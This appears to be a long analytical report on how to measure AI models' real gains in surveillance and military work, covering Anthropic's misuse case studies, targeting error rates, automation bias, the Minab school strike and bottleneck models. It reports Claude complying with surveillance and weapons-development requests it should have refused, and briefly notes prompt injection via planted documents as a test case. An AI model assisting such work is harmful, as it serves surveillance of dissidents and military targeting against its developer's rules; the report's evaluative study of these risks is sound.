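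Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether Claude also wrote intelligence dossiers. In its case study, Anthropic says that the consultant directed Claude to generate them for any phone number, but in its summary of trends it says that Claude only designed the software. The most likely explanation is that Claude wrote the code for a component in which another model writes the dossiers, since the finished platform ran entirely on local models. Anthropic's description suggests that local models were part of the design, in which case the ban ended Claude's help with development but did not change the running system. Axios reported that Mali "ultimately" deployed the platform on other models, which could instead mean that the ban forced a switch.

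The most quoted figure on China also needs careful reading. In its summary, Anthropic says that a religious affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Axios and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* repeated this. The detailed case study contains neither the monthly figure nor the unit's former size. It describes one operator running four streams of work and likens this to the work of a team.

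If one person in the office produced 2,000 investigations a month, the fewest that could count as "thousands", each would get about five minutes, assuming 22 eight-hour working days. So either several people work there, or many of the "investigations" are short summaries that nobody examines closely. Such summaries would still worry the people named in them, but they can't replace an analyst's investigations, so dividing the new output by the old would greatly overstate the gain.

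By contrast, Anthropic does give a volume for the opinion-monitoring contractor, 15 to 30 or more news articles a day. One person could read that many. Claude may have saved the contractor several hours of translating and formatting, but it did not allow monitoring on a scale that was previously impossible. Anthropic says the activity showed no novel capabilities and stood out for how thoroughly the contractor had fitted it into the bureaucracy.

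In the Syrian case, the model seems to have supplied a language skill. The operator spoke no Arabic but held conversations in the local dialect with potential recruits. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a lone contractor, who might not have attempted the job without this help. China's state security service can employ Arabic speakers, so the model would mostly save it time and money. Anthropic calls the operation the most mature of its surveillance cases but does not report that anybody agreed to work for the operator.

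Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases mostly support his view, but they don't rule out that cheaper surveillance lets governments watch more people. A government that can afford to watch only a thousand dissidents has to choose which ones. If watching each one becomes much cheaper, it can extend the same policy to people it used to ignore. Testing for this would require the length of the watchlists before and after governments began using AI, which no provider has.

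### Three military cases

The weapons intelligence case is the closest of the three to ordinary analysis. The user, who claimed to edit an internal defence publication and lead a team of three, had Claude collect public information on directed-energy weapons and draft briefings for senior leaders. One report was 23 pages long. Anthropic was impressed by the methods, which included ranking sources by credibility and assigning probabilities to possible suppliers, and judged the tradecraft to be state-grade. But an analysis that looks careful can still be wrong about the supplier. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the user found the right one can measure how much the team wrote, but not how much it learned.

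The air-defence software is more worrying because of who wrote it and what it was for. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software ranked targets and proposed which to suppress first. Claude clearly did a lot of the programming, and a small research team probably got its tool sooner as a result. That doesn't show that the tool gives good advice, which depends on its assumptions about real radars and missiles. Military institutes have written planning simulations for decades, so the baseline without Claude is a tool built more slowly or at greater expense, perhaps of similar quality.

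The cell in Yemen got as far as a field test, which apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. The failure does not mean that the uplift was zero, because new weapons often fail their first tests and Claude may have brought this one forward by months. The cell's stated ambitions, which included a missile with a range above 2,000 km, are not a measure of what Claude gave it either. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, and says that its view of the wider programme was limited.

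### Chinese military use of open-weight models

The developer of the air-defence software also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic does not name that model. It was probably open-weight, since those are the easiest to run privately, but an institute could have trained it for its own use. An older and more explicit example is ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool that researchers, including some from the same academy, built on Meta's open-weight Llama and described in a 2024 paper.

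Both examples come from researchers, and operational units do not necessarily adopt research prototypes. The examples show that people working for the PLA have tried open-weight models on military tasks, but not how widely the PLA uses them or whether its analysts do better work as a result.

The simplest explanation for the use of two models in the air-defence case is that Claude was better at writing the software, while the local model was safer for running it on a closed network. If the local model had been as good as Claude at everything, the user would have had little reason to use a foreign service that bans such work and might be monitoring the user's conversations. Mali's consultant divided the work in the same way. A closed model may therefore provide a large marginal uplift while a system is being built and almost none once it is running, so an evaluator should measure the two stages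 separately. Two cases are a weak basis for a general rule, but the distinction matters a great deal for estimating what a ban would achieve.

### Who gets caught, and who is telling

Anthropic says that its cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel. That is reasonable for a warning, but it makes the cases a poor basis for estimating the average gain. Suppose that 1,000 government users work with a model, of whom 100 gain a lot and 900 gain a little. The developer detects 30 of the first group (30 percent), whose heavy use attracts attention, and 27 of the second (3 percent). Large gains then make up more than half of the detected cases but only a tenth of all cases. If the developer publishes only the ten most striking cases, it will seem that every user gained a lot.

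Detection also misses some users, which has the opposite effect. Anthropic cannot see anyone who uses only local models, and it notes in its discussion of biology that users who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be less sophisticated. Its cases may therefore exclude the most capable intelligence services. Published cases are good evidence that a kind of use exists, but estimating how common it is would require at least the number of accounts Anthropic reviewed, the number it banned for military or surveillance work, and how often its investigators were wrong.

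The evidence is also limited because all the surveillance and weapons cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. Governments evidently found the weaker models useful enough to use routinely, but we can't tell from these cases what they would gain from the stronger ones.

Each source also has something to gain. Anthropic sells closed models with safeguards, and accounts of catching dangerous users make those safeguards look necessary. But it also admitted that Claude had complied with many requests it should have refused, which reflects poorly on those safeguards. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget, and its officials were praising the replacements for Anthropic while it defended the ban on the company in court. Palantir sells Maven, and CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir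 documents to explain what the platform does.

A claim is not stronger because more articles repeat it. Axios and The Next Web add Klein's comments to Anthropic's cases, but neither checked the cases independently. Independent corroboration is rarer, but it exists for a commercial surveillance platform aimed at users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic's findings closely matched a product brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files in 2023. The match supports Anthropic's account of what the vendor was building, but does not help establish how much Claude contributed.

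A developer could learn more from the misuse cases it already has. Its records include real tasks that an intelligence service chose, such as turning 30 articles into a briefing in a fixed format. The developer could replace the real people and events with invented ones, then run a small controlled trial in which analysts do the task with no model, with the best open-weight model and with the developer's own model. It can also measure the effect of a ban when the group's output is public, as it is for influence operations, by counting what the group publishes in the weeks before and after losing access and seeing how quickly it recovers.

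## Counting errors as well as speed

Most published figures on military AI measure output, such as the number of plans written or targets struck. Output alone is a misleading measure of uplift because the easiest way to increase it is to check less. An analyst who approves every lead without reading it will process more leads per hour than colleagues who read theirs. Some of the plans that software wrote in DASH-2 were not viable, and the strike totals from Iran include any mistaken strikes. An evaluator has to measure false alarms and misses as carefully as time taken.

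### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose software searches images containing 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 95 percent of the real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99 percent of everything else (its specificity).

| | Real targets | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 |

Precision, here the share of alerts that are right, is far lower than recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

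$$\text{precision} = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{95}{95 + 5} = 95\%$$

More than nine alerts in ten are wrong, although the software mistakes only 1 percent of harmless objects for targets. This happens because the base rate is low, with 999 harmless objects for every real target. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and other objects, the same software would have a precision of 99 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure and still badly mislead a buyer.

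Finding all 100 targets would raise precision only to 9.1 percent. To make half the alerts right, the developers would have to cut false alarms about tenfold by raising specificity to 99.9 percent. Accuracy, the share of all objects that the software labels correctly, is little help here because this software scores 99.0 percent, while a program that never raised an alert would score 99.9 percent.

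Many systems also attach a confidence score to each answer. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Good calibration lets a staff send doubtful cases to its best analysts. But if developers calibrate a system on a balanced test set, its confidence scores will be far too high in the field, where targets are rare, so evaluators have to check calibration on a realistic mix of targets and non-targets.

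### What human review adds

A person normally reviews alerts before anyone acts on them. If a careful reviewer passes 90 percent of the real targets and 5 percent of the false alarms, about 86 real targets and 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 9 to 63 percent. If a hurried reviewer passes 95 percent of the real targets and 30 percent of the false alarms, about 90 real targets and 300 false alarms remain, and precision rises to only 23 percent. The hurried reviewer is faster and has higher recall, so the worse process would look better in a report that gave only those two measures.

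Reviewing the 1,094 alerts carefully, at two minutes each, takes 36 hours, compared with six hours at 20 seconds each. Checking the alerts also won't reveal the five targets that the software missed. Somebody would have to search the images again to find them.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can check alerts independently. If the software raised an alert because of an old database entry, and the reviewer checks it against the same entry, the reviewer will miss the error no matter how long the check takes.

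### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test of it on military personnel. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features, such as the shape of the tail, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time, at random. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022 for the study reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

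Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These seem to be percentages of all easier trials with AI advice, half of which had correct advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, according to the paper's regression.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful, because in most of the 229 trials counted as rejections by cadets, the cadet probably already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Those 229 trials are nearly 90 percent of the roughly 258 in which the AI gave cadets correct advice, yet cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right by themselves.

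Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI (6.1 and 6.5 percent), so some of the deference that people blame on software would occur without it. An uplift study should therefore compare errors under bad AI advice with errors under bad human advice. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser came with a description of extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues consider this good judgement, and it is if the descriptions are honest, but it weakens review if a vendor inflates its test results.

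Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. In their first experiment, 135 people watched a quick series of images marked with enemy or ally symbols, then had to remember which symbol was on one of them. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, close to guessing.

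The most likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. People who reversed their answer had also been less confident at the start. If the guide explains the difference, giving reviewers something to check against will help more than telling them to be sceptical. Neither experiment used real targeting procedures, and both gave wrong advice about half the time. Real software should be wrong less often, but that may make matters worse. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

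In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) asked trained active-duty personnel to search sonar images for threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours, and analysed results from 36 of them. Detection held steady across three sessions with software that highlighted possible targets, but the operators' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The operators were rested in the only session without the software, so the study can't show how they would have done unaided when tired.

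Accuracy scores can't measure the effect of advice on questions that have no right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 US military cadets a human or a robot adviser for three months, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 percent changed their answer, with almost no difference between the human and robot advisers. Nearly all of those cadets changed their answer again after the opposite advice. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again, but an adviser's framing evidently can affect how staff weigh civilian harm.

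The design of the display can reduce the number of targets people miss. In cancer screening, where targets are also rare, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared ways of presenting the computer's cues. People missed 21 percent of cancers with one format and 32 percent with another, and the better format did not increase false alarms. Evaluators should therefore test the interface that staff will use as well as the model.

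### Public accuracy figures

The best-known figures for Maven date from 2024. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in evaluations by the XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Air Force Times reported that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather.

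These figures describe Maven's vision models, not a language model, and they don't separate false alarms from misses. A system that misses 40 percent of real targets but rarely raises a false alarm is very different from one whose alerts are wrong 40 percent of the time.

Developers have had two years to improve the software since then, but the Pentagon has published no newer figure. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that nobody outside the programme could tell whether the gap with human analysts had closed, widened or reversed. They also report that the Pentagon roughly halved the staff of its independent testing office in 2025. The public tests of general-purpose models on military imagery in 2026 are no substitute for a newer figure, because they used different systems and tasks.

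The other widely quoted figure is the 10 percent error rate of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The rate is an estimate by officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, and would mean that the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The magazine also reported that reviews took about 20 seconds. Israel's military disputes parts of the account. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong.

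Error rates are also harder to establish for judgements about people than for judgements about vehicles. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that if a model flags someone as a threat who never attacks, nobody can know whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. An evaluator can still test factual questions, such as whether two accounts belong to one person, but should not present that score as predictive accuracy.

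### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission's chair had earlier given a figure of more than 168 (UN News, 2026).

Press reports agree that outdated intelligence was central. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems did not exchange data. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound was probably on a target list built over decades, and that analysts had missed new walls and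 a separate entrance in satellite images.

Later reporting gave the software a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended attacking it, among other sites, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the attack. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

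These accounts are compatible. Maven could have worked as designed on a wrong record, and staff could have mistaken its recommendation for an independent check when it only repeated the record.

Claude's role remains unclear. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, whereas Albergotti's sources say it scanned and summarised documents. Futurism, relaying the New York Times, says Claude helped identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. None of these reports establishes whether Claude processed anything about this site. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

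The Pentagon's own findings might settle this, but they were still not public on November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, and lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them.

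A study of uplift needs to establish whether the strike would have happened without the AI. If the site had been on the list for years and human reviewers had passed it repeatedly, the military might have struck it anyway. But Maven cut the time needed to propose target lists from hours to minutes, and a slower process might have left time for someone to compare old images with new ones, or kept the site off the first day's list. The site's review history, the minutes reviewers spent on it, and a record of what Maven showed the reviewers could help investigators judge which is more likely. A test of object recognition would not have caught the error, because software can recognise a building perfectly and still have the wrong record of its use.

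### Deliberate deception

An adversary will try to cause both misses and false alarms. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Decoys cause false alarms, and in a sense the software produced one in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise when it found an inflatable tank.

Suppose an enemy adds 200 decoys to the 100,000 objects. The software flags 190, and the careful reviewer, who passes only 5 percent of ordinary false alarms, passes 60 percent of those decoys because they were designed to fool people. The software's precision falls only from 8.7 to 7.4 percent, but precision after review falls from 63 to 34 percent. Evaluators who test only the software would miss most of the drop in precision after review.

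Language models give an adversary another way to cause errors, by planting false reports or hiding instructions (prompt injection) in documents that a model will read. Kane and Chaudhry recommend testing for this again with every new model version. A trial should include some planted material and report errors on it separately, since nobody knows how much of it a real enemy will produce.

### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

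Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, whose rare accidents attract attention even though they crash less often than human drivers. The argument is plausible because people put off the tedious work of checking thousands of old records against new images and public listings, and language models are good at much of it.

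A model's effect on the number of mistaken strikes depends on whether the military uses the time saved to check targets or to strike more of them. If the share of mistaken strikes falls from 2 to 1 percent while the number of strikes rises from 300 to 1,000 a day, daily mistakes rise from six to ten. The total over the whole war could still fall if the military would have carried out the extra strikes later anyway. Evaluators therefore need to report both harm per strike and total harm.

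An army could test Albergotti's claim without a war. It would give two randomly assigned groups of analysts the same images, records and old target list, which would include sites that investigators have since established had become schools, clinics or homes. Only one group would have the model. The evaluator would count the changed sites each group caught and the valid targets it wrongly removed, and measure how long each group took. A benchmark such as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which assesses legal risk and moral harm in models' own military decisions, cannot replace this test because it involves no analysts.

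Wartime data would be the stronger test, but it is harder to collect. For every strike, the military would need to record which tool proposed the target, how long people reviewed it, and what harm military and outside investigators later found. It would also need to record the sites that AI or people removed from the target list, because prevented strikes leave no casualties to count. A fair comparison has to compare strikes on similar targets, since a commander may use AI more for moving vehicles than for fixed buildings.

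### Reporting speed and error together

In the example of the cell that checks tips, accuracy was assumed to be the same with every tool. Suppose instead that analysts trust the closed model more and check its answers less.

| Per day | No model | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads cleared | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| Cleared correctly | 36 | 85 | 90 |
| Passed on wrongly | 1 | 5 | 20 |
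| Closed wrongly | 3 | 10 | 10 |

An evaluator can combine the changes between any two columns:

$$\Delta V = \Delta C - a\,\Delta F - b\,\Delta M$$

- $\Delta C$ is the change in correctly cleared leads.
- $\Delta F$ is the change in leads passed on wrongly, and $\Delta M$ the change in leads closed wrongly.
- $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct leads that it would take to make up for one error of each kind.

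If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 1, moving from no model to the open-weight model is worth 49 − 20 − 7 = 22 correct leads a day. Moving from the open-weight model to the closed one is worth 5 − 75 = −70, although the closed model clears 20 more leads. The closed model is worth more than the open-weight one only if $a$ is below one third. The evaluator should publish the counts and let the people responsible choose the weights, because statistics can't settle how bad it is to pass on an innocent person's name.

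If a commander wants a single speed figure, the evaluator can first set a limit on errors. The cell using the closed model would check its work until it wrongly passed on no more than five leads a day, and the evaluator would then count the leads it cleared.

Some errors are too serious for higher output to make up for, and evaluators should report each one individually. These errors are also rare, so a trial may contain none. If 300 cases produce no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the usual 95 percent limit is three divided by the number of cases). At that rate, 1,000 targets would produce about ten. Evaluators should therefore fill part of the trial with cases where the error is likely, such as sites with outdated records, and measure how often staff make it with and without the model. They should then estimate from real files how common such cases are.

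## Working out whether faster tasks change military results

Even if a careful trial found that a model let analysts do one task 20 times faster without making more errors, it wouldn't show a commander whether the force would reach its targets in time, lose fewer people or end the fighting sooner. The task is one step in a process that also needs approvals, aircraft and weapons, and the enemy will react to whatever changes.

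### One fast step in a slow process

Say a headquarters needs 100 minutes to get from a first sighting to an order, and the task takes up 20 of them. The model cuts those 20 minutes to one. The other 80 minutes stay as they were, so the whole process takes 81 minutes and is only 100/81 = 1.23 times faster. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to argue that extra processors would speed up computers less than people hoped:

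$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As with the fivefold estimate for targeting, $p$ is the task's share of the original time and $S$ is the overall speedup. The task becomes $s$ times faster. Even if the task took no time, the whole process would be only 1.25 times faster.

An evaluator with limited time should spend it measuring $p$. If the model makes the 20-minute task five times faster instead of 20, the whole process takes 84 minutes instead of 81. But if the task had originally taken 40 of the 100 minutes, a 20-fold gain would cut the total to 62. The DASH planning sprints covered one step of 13, so nobody can use their results to work out how much faster the whole operation would be without times for the other 12. The rule also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a 25-minute legal check runs alongside the 20-minute task, speeding up the task saves no time overall.

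Even a small time saving can matter a great deal against a target that moves, though it makes almost no difference against a bridge. Suppose a truck with a rocket launcher stays at each hiding place for an hour on average and is equally likely to leave at any minute. The chance that it is still there after $t$ minutes is $e^{-t/60}$, which is 19 percent after 100 minutes and 26 percent after 81. Shortening the process by 19 percent, from 100 minutes to 81, therefore raises the chance that the truck is still there by over a third.

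### Queues

Getting one target through the process sooner is different from getting more targets through it. Suppose analysts nominate 30 targets an hour and lawyers can review 40, so all 30 go through. A model then raises nominations to 80 an hour. The lawyers can still review only 40, so output rises by a third, and after an eight-hour shift 320 nominations are waiting. If the lawyers review them in order, the next target nominated will wait eight hours, by which time a moving target will probably have gone.

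A better-run headquarters would rank the nominations and send the lawyers the best 40. Output would still be 40 an hour, but the targets would matter more. An evaluator who counted only approvals would miss that benefit.

Delays begin well before the lawyers are overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to office work with AI. If nominations arrive at random and one team reviews them, the average wait before a review starts is

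$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+c^2}{2} \cdot \tau$$

- $\rho$ is the share of the team's time that reviews take up.
- $\tau$ is the average time per review.
- $c$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average.

At 40 reviews an hour, $\tau$ is 1.5 minutes. If $c$ is 1, nominations wait an average of 4.5 minutes when 30 arrive each hour and 28.5 minutes, about six times as long, when 38 arrive.

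The formula also shows how a tool can save time on average and still lengthen the queue. Suppose three requests an hour reach an officer who needs exactly ten minutes for each. The average wait is five minutes. With a model's drafts, 95 percent of requests take four minutes, but 5 percent contain an error that takes another 80 minutes to correct. The average time spent on each request falls from ten minutes to eight, but the average wait rises to about 15 minutes because each bad draft delays the requests behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the "variance wedge". A trial that reported only the average time spent on each request would record the tool as an improvement.

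They also work out that a sensible reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked as the queue grows, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Phetmanee (2026) reaches a compatible result in *Constraint Migration*, a mathematical study of AI in cybersecurity teams. If the share of false alerts stays fixed, sending investigators more alerts than they can handle leaves their useful output flat. Their output falls only if the alerts become less accurate as their number rises.

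Neither paper includes observations of a military staff. A headquarters could check both predictions by logging when each nomination enters and leaves each queue and how many errors get through at busy times.

### Limits beyond the desk

In Phetmanee's model, a process can handle only as much work as its slowest stage can. Output rises only if every stage tied for slowest improves, and then another stage may become the limit. A hypothetical air force illustrates this.

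| Targets a day | No model | With the model | With the model and more weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors can confirm | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Analysts can prepare | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Lawyers and commanders can approve | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Aircraft and weapons can strike | 70 | 70 | 150 |
| **Output** | **60** | **70** | **90** |

The model makes the analysts four times as productive but raises output by only a sixth. Buying the weapons without the model would not have raised output.

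Weapons also run out. If the air force has 2,000 and uses one per target, they last 33 days at 60 strikes a day and 29 days at 70. The model lets the air force strike sooner but doesn't increase the total number of strikes. Earlier strikes may still help a lot if they destroy launchers before they fire.

The war with Iran probably reached a limit of this kind. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day, after hitting roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Project Maven's claimed capacity is now 5,000 targets a day. Strikes and targets are different units, and the slower pace may reflect a shortage of worthwhile targets as well as of weapons. But if the claim is even roughly right, preparing targets even faster would have added little in the later weeks of the campaign.

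Poor communications and limits on data sharing can delay a model as easily as they delay a person. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, that moving data between classification levels caused some of the longest delays (*Defense Command and Control*, 2025). A missing agreement between allies can also block sharing. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but it can't put them on one network unless they have agreed to share with each other. Links may also fail in the field. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army evaluated a new battlefield network early that year but left tests with interrupted or degraded links for later events.

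Governments deliberately limit the authority to strike. Phetmanee treats the stages where people must approve a strike as ones that AI cannot speed up, so the slowest of them sets the maximum speed of the whole process, however fast the machines become. An AI agent can take over part of a decision before anyone asks for approval. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent that chooses which sources to query determines what information the commander can use.

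A force can strike quickly and still choose targets that don't matter. Destroying 70 trucks a day raises the strike count but achieves little if the enemy replaces them overnight. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes using exchange ratios instead, which compare the losses each side suffers in fighting the other. It argues that specialised systems, such as those for target recognition and combining sensor data, affect these ratios more than large language models do. That is plausible for a single engagement but less convincing for a long campaign, in which staff also have to decide what to attack and how to keep units supplied.

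### What combat models add

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study military decisions, can link two models to estimate how faster tasks affect military results. A model of the process uses task times to calculate delays and numbers of targets. A combat model then uses those figures to calculate losses on each side. The researchers repeat the calculation with different inputs to find out which ones change the result.

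Many combat models build on equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of Blue and Red units, and each unit destroys enemy units at a rate of $b$ or $r$, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

It follows that $bB^2 - rR^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, so numbers count for more than effectiveness because they are squared. Two equally effective forces of 100 units destroy each other completely. If an analyst assumes that Blue's 1.23-fold faster process makes its units 1.23 times as effective, Blue wins with 44 units left. If the faster process makes them only 5 percent more effective, Blue wins with 22 left. Red could cancel the full gain by bringing 11 percent more units.

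The result therefore depends on how much of the time saved turns into effectiveness, and the equations say nothing about that. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, complain that such models leave command and manoeuvre "buried in the combat effectiveness constant". They split the constant into a physical part and an organisational part. For Blue, the organisational part is

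$$\Omega_B = O_B \cdot \frac{1 + \sin\Delta}{2}$$

$O_B$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well synchronized Blue's decision makers are. $\Delta$ is how far Blue is ahead of Red in a repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Red's formula is the same, except that the sign of $\Delta$ is reversed.

Ahern and colleagues' simulations show that a well-coordinated force can beat one that starts out stronger. But the formula builds in a very large advantage for speed. If both sides are equally well coordinated and Blue is a twelfth of a cycle ahead, Blue's factor is 0.75 and Red's is 0.25, so Blue's organisation makes it three times as effective as Red. If Blue is a quarter of a cycle ahead, Red's fire does no damage at all. Ahern and colleagues chose this relationship to represent a military theory and did not estimate it from battles. The most useful part for an evaluator may be $O_B$,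 because a tool that speeds up only some units can put them out of step with the rest and weaken the force.

This model covers decision speed in general and has no term for AI. No published campaign model appears to include a measured gain from a general-purpose AI model. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) notes that Lanchester-type models have seldom represented decision making. Queues form at approvals and in the links between headquarters, but theories of the decision cycle tend to describe a single decision maker and leave both out.

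More detailed simulations represent individual units. According to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), some include leadership, morale and training, which strongly affect the outcome. These simulations are more realistic, but someone has to guess a value for each added factor. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes research at West Point on letting commanders simulate courses of action during an operation, which current command systems don't support. A model's plans may do well in such a simulator only because they suit its rules.

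*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) warns that wargames cannot predict real events. The same caution applies to combat models, so a forecast that a language model will shorten a war by 12 percent would deserve no trust. An analyst can still reasonably use a combat model to find out whether an extra hour of warning matters more than an extra squadron, and which assumption would reverse the answer.

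### How fast organisations change

All these calculations assume that people use the tool and that the rest of the organisation adapts to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by two of the same authors, argued that in safety-critical fields AI's spread lags decades behind its invention.

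The Pentagon has been slow to change its procedures and networks, even though AI accounts and contracts can multiply quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while leading models change every few months. In a mid-2026 survey of defence officials, nobody reported a certification time under six months. The department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The Army's tentative goal for equipping 11 divisions and four corps with its new network is 2032, and GAO found neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. By contrast, Maven gained tens of thousands of users within a few years, and in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. An evaluator should therefore count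 how many headquarters have changed how they work, because the number of licences will overstate the effect.

The Pentagon has lacked a way to do this. Since 2019 it has pursued Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect data across the services and with allies, and it requested over $1.4 billion for the work in its 2025 budget. GAO found in April 2025 that the department had no framework to guide this spending or track progress towards its goals. Officials at several of the commands that run US operations couldn't explain how their own projects contributed. The department accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the one about a framework, saying an existing management process could serve that purpose once it matured. GAO's summary page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open.

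GAO's examples of success do not measure military results. The XVIII Airborne Corps said its team had processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation and might reach 5,000 with more advanced AI. It also counted 62 software updates in ten months as a 600 percent improvement in software efficiency. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets a day, and credited better data sharing and processing. The tenfold increase that CSIS reported for the first day of the war with Iran may be the same figure. If so, it is a prewar estimate of capacity and provides little evidence about language models.

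### Redesigning the process

A serious weakness of the slow-adoption argument is that an organisation can try to remove a bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that identifying one is only "the *starting point* of analysis". Suppose the other 80 minutes of the process consist of 50 spent moving information between offices, 15 on checking the law and the risk to civilians, and 15 on everything else. A headquarters that puts all its data in one system might cut the 50 minutes to five. Combined with the faster task, this would reduce the total from 100 minutes to 36, making the process 2.8 times as fast, compared with 1.23 times from the faster task alone.

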